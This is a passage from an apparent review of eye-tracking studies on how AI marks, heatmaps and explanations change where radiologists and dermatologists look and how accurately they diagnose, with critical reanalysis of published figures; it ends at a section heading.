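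The pituitary tumours in the same data show why a mismatch is hard to interpret. Both networks classified more than 94% of them correctly, but the hottest point lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including the choice of brain slice. The networks may have used such a shortcut, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong area. A useful cue that doctors had overlooked would produce the same mismatch. Testing the networks on scans from other hospitals would help distinguish a real sign of disease, which should still work there, from a quirk of the dataset, which probably wouldn't.

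Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, give a stronger reason for doubt. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid small patches of chest X-rays one at a time and recorded how each changed a model's answer. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma and for the general model Qwen3-VL, patches that received more of the model's attention tended to matter slightly less to the answer, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. On another set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. Both results are too weak to justify using the heatmap to find the evidence. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Software can still draw a heatmap for such a model, and a radiologist could not tell from it that the image had hardly affected the answer.

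Sadanandan and Behzadan ran the same location tests on Grad-CAM heatmaps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers, and both sets scored clearly better than shuffled heatmaps. But the hottest point in one classifier's heatmaps fell within the radiologists' outline only 37.5% of the time. Grad-CAM, the older method, has done better than the newer ones, but not well enough for a clinician to assume that the red patch marks the finding.

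### Gaze as a yardstick and as training data

Gaze is also a less certain standard than researchers assume in these comparisons. In *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, Lee, Go and colleagues (2026) examined 987 findings that radiologists had mentioned in their reports. The radiologists had fixated at least once on 99.5% of them, but when the researchers mapped all the gaze from a reading, the peak fell on a given finding only 41% of the time. A map of where that type of finding usually occurs, made without gaze data, reached 50%. When the researchers used only the gaze from 1.5 seconds before the radiologist began the sentence about the finding until the sentence ended, the figure for gaze rose to 62%. A model that learned how to weight each fixation reached 82.5%.

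A heatmap for one diagnosis may therefore differ from where a radiologist looked during a whole reading simply because the radiologist was also checking for other conditions. This may be why the 2021 Grad-CAM heatmaps matched gaze best when the researchers blended the maps for all 14 of the model's labels, including conditions the patient did not have.

Asking clinicians to imagine where they would look is an unreliable way to compare their gaze with a heatmap. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, raters thought about which regions they would focus on, then estimated how much these overlapped with a Grad-CAM heatmap. They reported strong agreement in 74.7% of cases. But people are poor at reporting where they have looked, and seeing the heatmap could have influenced these raters' answers.

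*GazeXPErT* (Wu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a reader can look straight at a tumour without recognising it. The team recorded 13 readers searching 346 whole-body cancer scans. A lesion counted as recognised only when the reader pressed a key to select it and then accepted, rejected or resized a box around it. With these data, a heatmap could be compared with what readers recognised as well as where they looked, although a keypress doesn't reveal which feature persuaded them.

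Developers increasingly use gaze to train models as well as to evaluate them. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 41 studies that combined eye tracking with deep learning and recommended gaze for both purposes. The gains in accuracy from adding gaze can be small. In *FixationFormer* (2026), adding radiologists' gaze to a strong image model raised its accuracy by about 1 to 2.5 percentage points on one set of chest X-rays but did not improve it on another.

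An overlay trained on expert gaze may be a good guide to where an expert would look, but a clinician can't use its resemblance to expert gaze as independent evidence that the model reached its diagnosis for the right reasons. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, trained the vision-language model Gaze-X on the eye movements of five radiologists. A preprint of the work, *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), reports a similarity of 0.89 between the model's attention maps and those of two of the radiologists, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The two radiologists scored 0.94 with each other. Some of the model's similarity to them could come from the shared habit of looking at the lungs. The rest shows that the model learned to predict where radiologists look, as intended. The same limit applies to an overlay that developers trained on expert gaze for retinal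 scans.

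## Radiologists reading with and without AI marks

The simplest way to test how an AI's marks change radiologists' visual search is to record the same radiologists' eye movements with and without the marks.

Such experiments began before deep learning. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, tracked the eyes of 47 people without medical training as they looked for a faint target in a cloudy, computer-generated background. For some of them, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, marks showing where a target might be improved detection overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than they missed equivalent targets when there were no marks. In the second experiment, marks giving information about what an item was brought no benefit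 and no significant increase in missed unmarked targets. People with marks searched less of the image in both experiments, so a narrower search didn't always go with more misses.

Later studies found similar costs and benefits in medical images. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people searching mammograms were more likely to misidentify a mass if it fell outside the CAD prompt. In a British eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), CAD drew radiologists' attention to polyps sooner on CT scans of the colon but made them spend longer on the scans.

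### Accuracy and gaze in the Dutch mammography experiment

The twelve radiologists in the Dutch experiment judged mammograms more accurately with AI. They scored their suspicion for each woman from 0 to 100 by setting a slider between "normal" and "malignant". Gommers and colleagues summarised the scores as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen woman with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The average AUC rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it.

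The change in recall decisions was less certain. Radiologists recalled 87.2% of the women with cancer when they had AI and 81.7% when they didn't (P = .06). They correctly cleared 91.1% of the healthy women with AI and 89.0% without it (P = .46).

The radiologists' gaze was more concentrated when they read with AI. On average, it covered 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1% without AI, while time on the cancers rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Ten of the twelve radiologists covered less of the breast with AI. There was no evidence of a difference in reading time, which averaged 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it, or in the time to first fixation on the cancer, which averaged 3.4 seconds without AI and 3.8 with it.

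With AI support, radiologists spent less time on examinations that the AI rated low risk (20.1 seconds instead of 25.1) and more on those it rated medium-high (47.2 instead of 36.7), so the average reading time does not show either change. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores reassured radiologists and high ones prompted a second, more careful look.

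Both responses helped because the AI's ratings were nearly always reliable. The next table uses figures from Gommers to show how many of the radiologists' decisions were correct in each risk category.

| AI risk category | Women | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, no cancer | 47 | 529 of 564 | 554 of 564 |
| Intermediate, no cancer | 24 | 250 of 288 | 247 of 288 |
| Intermediate, cancer | 4 | 22 of 48 | 19 of 48 |
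| Medium-high, no cancer | 4 | 22 of 48 | 19 of 48 |
| Medium-high, cancer | 12 | 79 of 144 | 89 of 144 |
| Very high, cancer | 59 | 634 of 708 | 677 of 708 |

The AI rated no cancer as low risk and no healthy woman as very high risk. Its ratings were misleading for only eight women: four with cancer rated intermediate and four without cancer rated medium-high. Radiologists made slightly fewer correct decisions about both groups when they had AI. The difference was only six readings in total, too few to establish automation bias, but automation bias would produce a change in this direction.

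One of the four healthy women in the medium-high category was 59 years old. Six radiologists recalled her when they read alone, and ten did with AI. In general, when radiologists switched from clearing a woman to recalling her, they took longer over her mammogram with AI than they had without it, whether she was healthy or had cancer. They spent part of the extra time marking the suspicious spot, which they had to do whenever they recalled someone.

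The AI alone had an AUC of 0.99, higher than the radiologists achieved with its help, so their reliance fell short of Schemmer and colleagues' practical standard for appropriate reliance. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe wrote that the radiologists could apparently have trusted this AI more. He calculated that it could have cleared half of the healthy women without missing a cancer. His calculation applies to these 150 examinations, and Gommers and colleagues caution that the AI's performance on its own in real screening remains uncertain. The AI was also wrong too rarely for the experiment to show whether radiologists who trusted it more would have noticed its errors.

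### Finding the cancer or looking at it for longer

The AI could have helped by leading radiologists to cancers they would not have looked at, or by making them look longer at places they would have looked at anyway. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. Without AI, radiologists first fixated on the cancer after an average of 3.4 seconds, so a mark could not have sped them up much. The marks also appeared only after radiologists clicked a button, so the time to first fixation is weak evidence of how quickly a visible mark would draw the eye.

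That average also leaves out readings in which the radiologist never looked at the cancer, because they have no first fixation. If a mark led her to the cancer after 20 seconds, the reading would be included and would raise the AI average. There were about eleven fewer search errors with AI, and eleven extra readings with a first fixation at 20 seconds would raise the average by about 0.2 seconds, half of the observed difference. The marks could therefore have led radiologists to a few cancers they would otherwise not have looked at, even though the average time to first fixation didn't fall.

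Radiologists may have spent the extra second on the cancers judging the tissue, or looking at the AI's circle and reading its score, which were in the same place. They may also have spent some of it marking the spot when they recalled a woman, but that can't explain much of the difference. They recalled only 50 more cancers with AI, out of 900 readings, so each annotation would have had to take about 18 seconds to account for all of it.

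Gommers and colleagues also checked whether radiologists had marked the right place. When a recall counted as correct only if the annotation was within 7 mm of the lesion, the AUC still rose from 0.90 to 0.93. So the improvement didn't come merely from recalling more women because the AI had rated them as high risk. But radiologists could also have marked the right place by copying the AI's mark.

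When reading with AI, radiologists covered 7.5% of the breast before they used the button to turn on the marks and 4.7% afterwards. Gommers and colleagues conclude that radiologists began with their usual search and then concentrated on the marked regions, and that showing the marks only on request may limit automation bias. However, the same radiologists covered 11.1% when they read without AI. If the examinations behind the 7.5% and 11.1% averages are comparable, radiologists had already cut back their own search before they saw a mark, perhaps because of the risk category or because they knew that marks were available.

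### Boxes that appear with the image

In the Japanese chest X-ray experiment, the boxes appeared with the image. Matsumoto and colleagues analysed gaze on the 96 X-rays in which a box correctly marked a nodule or mass. With boxes, the three radiologists looked at the lesion sooner and also viewed more of the lungs.

| | Mammograms (12 radiologists) | Chest X-rays (3 radiologists) |
|---|---|---|
| When the marks appeared | On request | At once |
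| Session with AI marks | Second | First |
| Reading time with marks | No clear difference | 4.9 seconds longer |
| Time to first fixation on the lesion | No clear difference | 1.3 seconds shorter |
| Time on the lesion | 1.0 second longer | 1.3 seconds longer |
| Coverage | 1.5 percentage points lower | 10.5 percentage points higher |

Matsumoto and colleagues describe the pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly" and suggest that the effect of AI marks on search depends on the type of image and the task. The order of the sessions could also explain the difference in coverage. In both experiments, radiologists covered less in the second session, when they had already seen the images. The Dutch radiologists had AI in the second session, while the Japanese radiologists had it in the first. If people search familiar images less, session order alone would make AI appear to reduce coverage in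 the Dutch experiment and increase it in the Japanese one. Gaps of at least seven weeks in the Netherlands and two weeks in Japan should have weakened memories of particular images, but the Japanese radiologists may also have become quicker at the task.

Session order does not explain the other gaze results as easily. In both experiments, radiologists looked at a lesion for longer when it was correctly marked, whether the marks came in the first session or the second. The Japanese radiologists also found lesions faster in their first session, when they had boxes, even though practice should have made them faster in the second. This suggests that a mark visible from the start helps radiologists find a lesion sooner. It remains unclear whether marks widen or narrow the rest of the search.

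### One radiologist who agreed with the boxes

More looking did not always mean more independent judgement. Matsumoto and colleagues reported how many of each radiologist's answers changed between sessions, so rough versions of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can be calculated. In the next table, a missing box counts as advice that the lungs were normal. The two reliance columns leave out the 12 X-rays that had both an unboxed lesion and a false box elsewhere, because an answer to those could be partly right.

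| Experience | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Unboxed lesions found without boxes | Unboxed lesions found with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 0.59 (19 of 32) | 0.95 (18 of 19) | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 5 years | 0.97 (33 of 34) | 0.27 (4 of 15) | 16 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| 1 year | 0.70 (26 of 37) | 0.82 (14 of 17) | 11 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The radiologist with five years of experience agreed with the boxes almost every time, finding 95 of the 96 boxed lesions but only two of the 24 unboxed ones. Reading earlier without boxes, the same radiologist had found 16 of those 24. The radiologist also accepted eight of the 12 false boxes on normal X-rays. With boxes, the radiologist's sensitivity was 80.8% and specificity was 81.7%, close to the 80% that the researchers had set for the boxes.

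This radiologist's answers suggest that the boxes largely replaced judgement, but the gaze data did not show this. On the correctly boxed X-rays, median time on the lesion rose from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds and median coverage of the lungs rose from 47% to 53%, as one would expect if the boxes had guided inspection. The radiologist read quickly, at about five seconds per X-ray compared with more than 13 for each of the other two, but had been just as quick without boxes.

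Agreeing with the boxes still improved this radiologist's total score. The radiologist read 133 of the 180 X-rays correctly without the boxes and 146 with them. Someone who called every boxed X-ray abnormal and every unboxed one normal would have been right about 144. The gain came partly from correctly identifying more normal X-rays. The radiologist also found 16 more of the boxed lesions but 14 fewer of the unboxed ones, so the total number of lesions found hardly changed.

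These figures describe one person, and radiologists vary between sessions. For example, the most experienced reader wrongly reported lesions on more of the unboxed normal X-rays in the session with boxes than in the session without them, and trusting the display can't explain that. But a change from 16 to two is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation.

### Whether AI disrupts a trainee's search

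Radiologists learn to search an X-ray in a routine order so they don't leave anything out. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, tested whether AI disturbs that routine. Six residents and six expert cardiothoracic radiologists read 50 chest X-rays before, during and after using AI. The AI, AI-Rad Companion, annotated the images and gave confidence scores.

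The researchers divided each X-ray into a seven-by-seven grid and recorded the order in which a reader fixated on the cells. If each cell has its own letter, a reading becomes a string. The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A common way to normalise this distance is to divide it by the length of the longer string, so that 0 means identical routes and 1 means nothing matches.

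Suppose a resident's usual route is A, B, C, D, E. The next table compares it with four invented routes. In the last three, the AI has marked something in cell D.

| New route | Changes needed | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, F, E | Delete B, insert F | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| D, A, B, C, D, E | Insert D at the start | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| D, E, A, B, C | Insert D and E at the start, delete them from the end | 4/5 = 0.80 |
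| D, E, D | Delete A, B and C, insert D at the end | 4/5 = 0.80 |

A resident who glances at the mark and then does her usual search scores only 0.17. The last two routes both score 0.80, although one visits every cell of the usual route in a new order and the other skips three. The measure also counts a move to the neighbouring cell as being as large a change as a move to the opposite lung.

Belde and colleagues found that viewing was less systematic with AI and stayed that way after the AI was removed. The residents' viewing routes became much more dissimilar with AI and did not return to their earlier pattern afterwards, while the experts' routes showed no significant change in any condition. The researchers conclude that AI may interfere with the search habits trainees are still forming.

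The result after the AI marks were removed is the most worrying, because the marks could no longer be drawing the eye. But it may reflect the fixed order of the conditions, since residents could have become tired, bored or more familiar with the task. The experts followed the same order and didn't change significantly, which is evidence against a general effect of tiredness but not against one that is stronger in beginners. A less systematic route also isn't necessarily worse, as the third invented route shows. The residents risked missing lesions that the AI hadn't marked if they skipped parts of the lungs, but they may have lost little if they only visited the same parts in a different order.

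### AI findings in the report instead of on the image

AI can also change how people look at an image even when it doesn't mark the image. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues put the AI's findings in a report form beside the X-ray. Eight readers each reported 35 bedside chest X-rays from intensive care in three ways: typing free text, filling in a template, and correcting a template that an AI had already filled in. The template asked for the severity of findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

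Four of the readers were novices, two of them medical students. The other four were residents who had completed their training in reading X-rays but were not yet board-certified. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the majority vote of six expert radiologists, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Free text | Empty template | AI-filled template |
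|---|---|---|---|
| Novices: agreement with experts (κ) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Novices: seconds per report | 114 | 51 | 31 |
| Novices: seconds fixating the X-ray | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
| Residents: agreement with experts (κ) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Residents: seconds per report | 62 | 24 | 19 |
| Residents: seconds fixating the X-ray | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

Comparing the two templates isolates the effect of the AI. With the AI's suggestions, novices spent about half as long looking at the X-ray and became as accurate as the residents. The residents looked for about as long as before and improved less. None of the gaze differences between the two templates was statistically significant, but with only four readers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

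If novices really did look less with the AI, it seems to have replaced their own search more than guided it. The AI scored 0.81 on its own, so a novice could improve by leaving its entries unchanged. But the novices changed some entries, or they would have scored 0.81 too. Khoobi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that readers engaged critically with the suggestions. Overall, however, the readers' edits made the form agree less with the experts. The researchers had described the AI as a work in progress, and six of the eight readers reported low trust in it. The readers may have overruled correct suggestions because they distrusted the AI in general, rather than because they had good reason to doubt it on a particular X-ray.

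The order of sessions was again fixed. Everyone used the AI-filled template last, on X-rays they had already reported twice, and this familiarity could have reduced the time they spent both reporting and looking. Accuracy didn't improve significantly between the first and second sessions, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain why it rose in the third.

With the templates, readers also concentrated on the parts of the X-ray that the form covered, and tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the lungs and heart. The form had no space for a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Readers' attention shifted in the same way with the empty template, so the AI wasn't responsible. The design of a reporting form can therefore reduce reading time and coverage, whatever the AI does.

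### Novices and experts

The chest X-ray studies by Belde and colleagues and by Khoobi and colleagues both suggest that AI changes beginners' gaze more than experienced readers' gaze, but they define the two groups differently. The more experienced readers in the German template study were residents with two to four years of clinical experience, the same rank as the novices in the other study. Their gaze stayed stable, which suggests that AI doesn't disrupt residents in general. The disruption may be limited to the first year or two, or it may require marks on the image, which the template study didn't use.

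The least experienced radiologists in the Dutch experiment had read screening mammograms for four years. In the individual results that Gommers reports, the more experienced radiologists changed their gaze at least as much as the others. Among the seven with ten or more years of experience, average coverage fell from 11.4% to 9.5%, and time spent looking at the cancers rose by 1.3 seconds. Among the other five, coverage fell from 10.5% to 9.6%, and time spent looking at the cancers rose by 0.6 seconds. The groups are too small for these differences to mean much, but the results don't support the view that experience keeps a radiologist's search unchanged.

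Experience also did not determine how people used the advice. The AUC improved by about 0.03 in both Dutch groups. The most experienced radiologist (32 years) had the same AUC with and without AI but recalled women much more readily with it, finding 11 more cancers and recalling 12 more healthy women. In Japan, the radiologist who followed the boxes most closely was neither the most nor the least experienced. Average results for experts can hide opposite responses to AI among individual readers.

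### What a comparison with unaided reading leaves out

Average changes in gaze don't show whether radiologists checked the marks that were wrong. The Dutch AI produced too few seriously misleading ratings to study. The Japanese experiment included 36 X-rays with a missing box, a false box or both, but its main gaze analysis covered only the correct boxes. The radiologist who accepted eight of the 12 false boxes on normal X-rays may have examined each one closely and been persuaded, or may have barely looked. Teaching radiologists which normal structures the AI mistakes for lesions might help in the first case, but in the second they would first need to examine the marked areas more closely. Finding out whether radiologists check wrong marks requires a study designed around AI errors, such as the eye-tracked mammography experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues in *Automation bias in action*.

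These comparisons also test several kinds of AI information at once. The Dutch radiologists received a risk category, the location of each suspicious spot and a score for it, any of which could have changed where they looked. To isolate the effect of showing the location, researchers would need a third condition in which radiologists saw only the category.

Results for boxes and circles may not carry over to heatmaps either. A box marks a definite area to check and leaves the tissue inside it visible, whereas a heatmap fades out gradually, may spread well beyond the lesion and tints the tissue the radiologist needs to judge. The absence of a box also implies that the AI found nothing, but software often scales a heatmap's colours to its own hottest point, which puts a red patch even on a normal X-ray. A radiologist would then have to decide on every normal image whether the red patch meant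 anything, whereas the reader in Japan seems to have treated the lack of a box as an all-clear.

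## Experiments that compare AI with and without explanations

Two eye-tracking experiments compared an AI's answers with and without an explanation to isolate the explanation's effect. The first used photographs of moles and the second chest X-rays. In both, the explanation named features that a clinician could look for in the image.

### Outlined features on photographs of moles

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles. Each dermatologist received one of three sets of 16 magnified photographs. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, but the dermatologists didn't know the proportion. Biopsies had confirmed the diagnosis of every lesion.

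In the first phase, the dermatologists saw each photograph with the AI's diagnosis, either "melanoma" or "nevus" (a mole). About three weeks later they saw the same photographs and diagnoses in the same order, with an explanation added. The display named a feature, such as grey patterns or black dots, and outlined the region where the AI had detected it. It included only the explanation in which the AI was most confident.

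The named feature isn't necessarily the reason for the diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the system, which diagnosed melanoma whenever it detected at least two melanoma features. For the 2025 version, the researchers gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so that it could also learn from photographs without feature labels. The two outputs share most of the network, but the diagnosis no longer follows from the features by a fixed rule. If a dermatologist sees that the outlined feature is absent, the explanation is wrong, but the diagnosis may still be right.

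Fifty-one of the dermatologists took part online, and software estimated their gaze from a webcam. The other 25 took part in person and wore an eye tracker.

The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a dermatologist classified correctly. It rose from 79.9% with plain AI to 82.7% with explanations (P = .013). Each dermatologist classified 16 lesions, so the gain of 2.8 percentage points amounts to about nine extra correct answers for every 20 dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0% in the webcam group and from 84.0% to 86.3% in the on-site group, although the on-site increase was not statistically significant on its own.

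The gain was not related to experience. A preprint of the study gives accuracy by experience for 61 of the dermatologists, and their average gain works out at only about 1.6 points. The other 15 must therefore have gained seven to eight points on average, so a fifth of the participants contributed about half the improvement.

### Whether practice could explain the gain

The dermatologists all used the AI without explanations first, so they may have improved because they had practised the task, remembered some of the photographs or taken more care the second time. No group used the AI that way both times, so there was no measure of how much dermatologists would improve without explanations.

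Chanda and colleagues think memory is an unlikely explanation, because radiology studies suggest that physicians have limited ability to recognise medical images they have seen before. One of the studies they cite, from 2011, appears to be the one that *Bringing light to the reading room* (2026) describes as finding clear recognition of images that reappeared after a short period. The 2026 experiment left more than six months between readings. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* cites a recommendation to wait at least two weeks, which the dermatology experiment did, but warns that clinicians may remember difficult cases for a long time. A dermatologist who remembered hesitating over a mole might have reconsidered it in the second phase even without an explanation.

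The practice effect would not have to be large to account for most of the gain. The effect size that Chanda and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5 points for the gain. If practice alone added two points, explanations would have added less than one, which is too little for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

The 2024 experiment gives a rough idea of how much practice might add. Its 116 clinicians also used plain AI first and then AI with explanations, and their accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 73.2% (P = .34). Practice therefore doesn't seem to add three points every time, unless the explanations in that experiment lowered accuracy and hid the benefit of practice. That might have happened, since the display was more crowded and the clinicians also had to rate their confidence and trust. The fixed order could still account for some or all of the gain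 in 2025.

A crossover design would help to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of practice. Half of the dermatologists would start with explanations and half without, and then they would swap. Practice would benefit both displays equally instead of favouring the explanations. Twelve of the studies in the systematic review used a crossover design.

### Following the AI when it was right and when it was wrong

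The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the dermatologists became better at recognising the AI's mistakes. Chanda and colleagues don't report how often the dermatologists in the 2025 experiment followed the AI's correct and incorrect diagnoses. However, the published results cover all 400 of the on-site group's readings in each phase, so these numbers can be estimated for that group.

There were only two possible diagnoses, so a dermatologist who overruled a wrong AI was always right. Subtracting the number of correct answers from the number of agreements therefore gives

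agreements − correct answers = wrong advice followed − wrong advice overruled.

With plain AI, the dermatologists agreed with the AI in 342 readings and were correct in 336, a difference of six. With explanations, they agreed in 355 and were correct in 345, a difference of ten. Whatever the AI's error rate, these differences mean that the dermatologists followed wrong advice slightly more often than they overruled it in both phases.

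The remaining numbers depend on the AI's accuracy, which was 86.5% on the test images that the photographs came from. The next table assumes that the AI was equally accurate on those photographs and gave the same diagnoses in both phases.

| On-site group | Plain AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 312 of 346 (90%) | 323 of 346 (93%) |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 30 of 54 (56%) | 32 of 54 (59%) |

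Dermatologists agreed with the AI slightly more often when it gave explanations, whether it was right or wrong. They still gained overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose by only two readings, too few to show that explanations made over-reliance worse. But these numbers give no sign that explanations helped dermatologists detect errors.

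The 2024 experiment found a similar pattern. Clinicians' agreement with the AI rose from 77.1% to 79.5% when they had explanations. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this increase was not statistically significant. The clinicians also reported more confidence in their own diagnoses and more trust in the AI's decisions.

### Whether more fixations mean more mental effort

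In 2025, dermatologists made more fixations per photograph when they had explanations, and more when their diagnosis differed from the AI's.

| Mean fixations per photograph | Webcam group | On-site group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI, agreed | 8.2 | 19.4 |
| Plain AI, disagreed | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| With explanations, agreed | 9.8 | 22.6 |
| With explanations, disagreed | 17.1 | 28.7 |

When the AI gave explanations, fixations rose by about 21% in the webcam group and 15% in the on-site group, weighted by the number of readings. The webcam figures cover only 353 of that group's 816 readings in each phase. Practice probably doesn't explain the rise, since it would more likely make clinicians look less.

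RealEye, the company that makes the webcam software, interpreted the increase as a sign that explanations tended to raise cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires. Its *When Eye-tracking Meets AI in Dermatology* (2024) also states that dermatologists looked longer at the parts of the screen containing explanations. But Chanda and colleagues report only the number of fixations per photograph, without separating those on the explanation from those on the lesion. They conclude that explanations "did not reduce the cognitive load" and may have redirected it towards understanding the AI's reasons.

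Fixation counts rose in both groups, so they do not support the idea that explanations reduced mental strain. Concluding that explanations increased strain requires assuming that more fixations mean more effort.

Results from Chanda and colleagues suggest that dermatologists looked slightly more at harder lesions even when the AI gave explanations. The study scored each lesion's difficulty by how much the dermatologists disagreed about it. With plain AI, the correlation between difficulty and number of fixations was 0.14. With explanations, it was 0.01 overall but 0.13 in each of the two groups when they were analysed separately. The correlation probably disappeared in the combined data because the groups had such different fixation counts. The on-site group made twice as many fixations as the other group and was also more accurate, so its lesions may have had lower difficulty scores, which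 would make high fixation counts seem to go with easy lesions. The combined result is therefore not good evidence that explanations made difficult cases easier.

Fixation count is a doubtful measure of cognitive load. The display with explanations contained more to look at. Across both groups, dermatologists made about 2.5 extra fixations per photograph, at an average of 0.31 seconds each, which adds less than 0.8 seconds. They could have spent that time reading the name of the feature. The count also depends heavily on the equipment. The on-site group made about twice as many fixations as the webcam group on the same task, but the task probably did not take them twice the effort.

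Psychologists also disagree about how fixations relate to mental effort. *Prediction of intrinsic and extraneous cognitive load with oculometric and biometric indicators* (Ekin, Krejtz and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people made more fixations under higher load and another in which they made fewer, longer ones. The paper also distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the task, from extraneous load, which comes from how the material is presented. An explanation could reduce intrinsic load by identifying the feature a dermatologist should judge while increasing extraneous load by adding text and outlines, and a fixation count can't separate the two effects.

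In *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 studies, Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026) warn that the same gaze pattern can have different psychological causes. This ambiguity applies to the on-site group, where more experienced dermatologists made far fewer fixations with plain AI (a correlation of −0.78). They may have needed less effort or looked less carefully. In the preprint's combined figures for both groups, dermatologists with more than ten years of experience were no more accurate than those with one to three.

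Researchers could instead ask dermatologists to rate their effort after each phase, or they could measure the dermatologists' pupils, which tend to widen as a task becomes more demanding. Pupils also respond to light, so the displays with and without explanations would have to be equally bright.

Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI. This is easier to interpret than the extra fixations with explanations, because the dermatologists saw the same kind of display whether they agreed or not. But an ambiguous lesion could both attract more fixations and make disagreement more likely. Extra fixations also didn't reliably go with good decisions. If the AI's accuracy was again 86.5%, its diagnosis was correct in about half of the cases where the on-site group saw explanations and disagreed with it.

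### A card that says what to check on a chest X-ray

Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, measured more directly whether an explanation prompts people to look back at the image. Their 56 participants were 26 medical students on clinical placements, 18 resident physicians and 12 attending physicians. All of them read chest X-rays at least once a week, but the researchers don't say how many, if any, were radiologists.

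Each participant judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Each X-ray came with advice labelled as coming from an AI, but the researchers had written it themselves. They made the advice correct for 18 X-rays and wrong for six, and did not tell participants how reliable it was. They counted an answer as wrong if it contradicted the X-ray's label in a public dataset, and did not have a doctor independently confirm the diagnosis.

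Half of the participants could click a "View evidence" button to open a card, and the other half saw the same screen without the button. The card listed a region to check and what to look for there, such as blunting of the costophrenic angle, the normally sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. It contained no heatmap, confidence score or second diagnosis. The researchers call this a verifiable explanation because a reader can compare it with the X-ray. If the AI reported an effusion but the corner looked sharp, the reader would have a specific reason to doubt the answer.

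Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers mapped their gaze onto the X-ray, the AI's answer and the card. The researchers counted each gaze shift between the AI's answer and the X-ray, in either direction, as a "switch". The count excludes shifts between the card and the X-ray, although the card most directly prompts that comparison.

| When the AI was wrong | No explanation | Explanation available |
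|---|---|---|
| Switches between the AI's answer and the X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Switches per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Time spent looking at the X-ray | 4.26 seconds | 5.12 seconds |

The additional 2.5 switches amount to little more than one extra return to the X-ray. Participants spent longer on the task, but this does not fully explain the increase, because switches per second also rose. The share of time they spent on the X-ray hardly changed, so they did not shift their attention from the AI's answer to the image.

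Explanations increased the time participants spent looking at the X-ray more when the AI was wrong, as one would want from a useful explanation. The researchers' statistical model implies an increase of about 24% when the advice was wrong and 13% when it was right, a statistically significant difference. Han and colleagues also used the background text to warn half of the participants in each group that a mistake could delay further tests or treatment, but the warning had no significant effect on any of the gaze measures.

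The cause of the extra looking is uncertain because the groups differed in training and the main analysis did not adjust for it. The group with explanations included 15 students and five attending physicians, compared with 11 and seven in the other group. Less experienced people may look more regardless of the display, as the less experienced dermatologists did. The difference in training would not so easily explain why the gap between the groups widened when the AI was wrong.

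Every participant also got wrong advice on the same six X-rays. If those X-rays were unusually ambiguous, people would have studied them more even with correct advice. Comparing the two groups on those six X-rays avoids this problem, since both groups saw the same images and advice. But the group without explanations had no card, so a button offering more information might have slowed people down whatever the card contained. A third group with a card of general facts about effusions would show whether pointing to a visible feature made the difference.

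### Whether more checking led to better decisions

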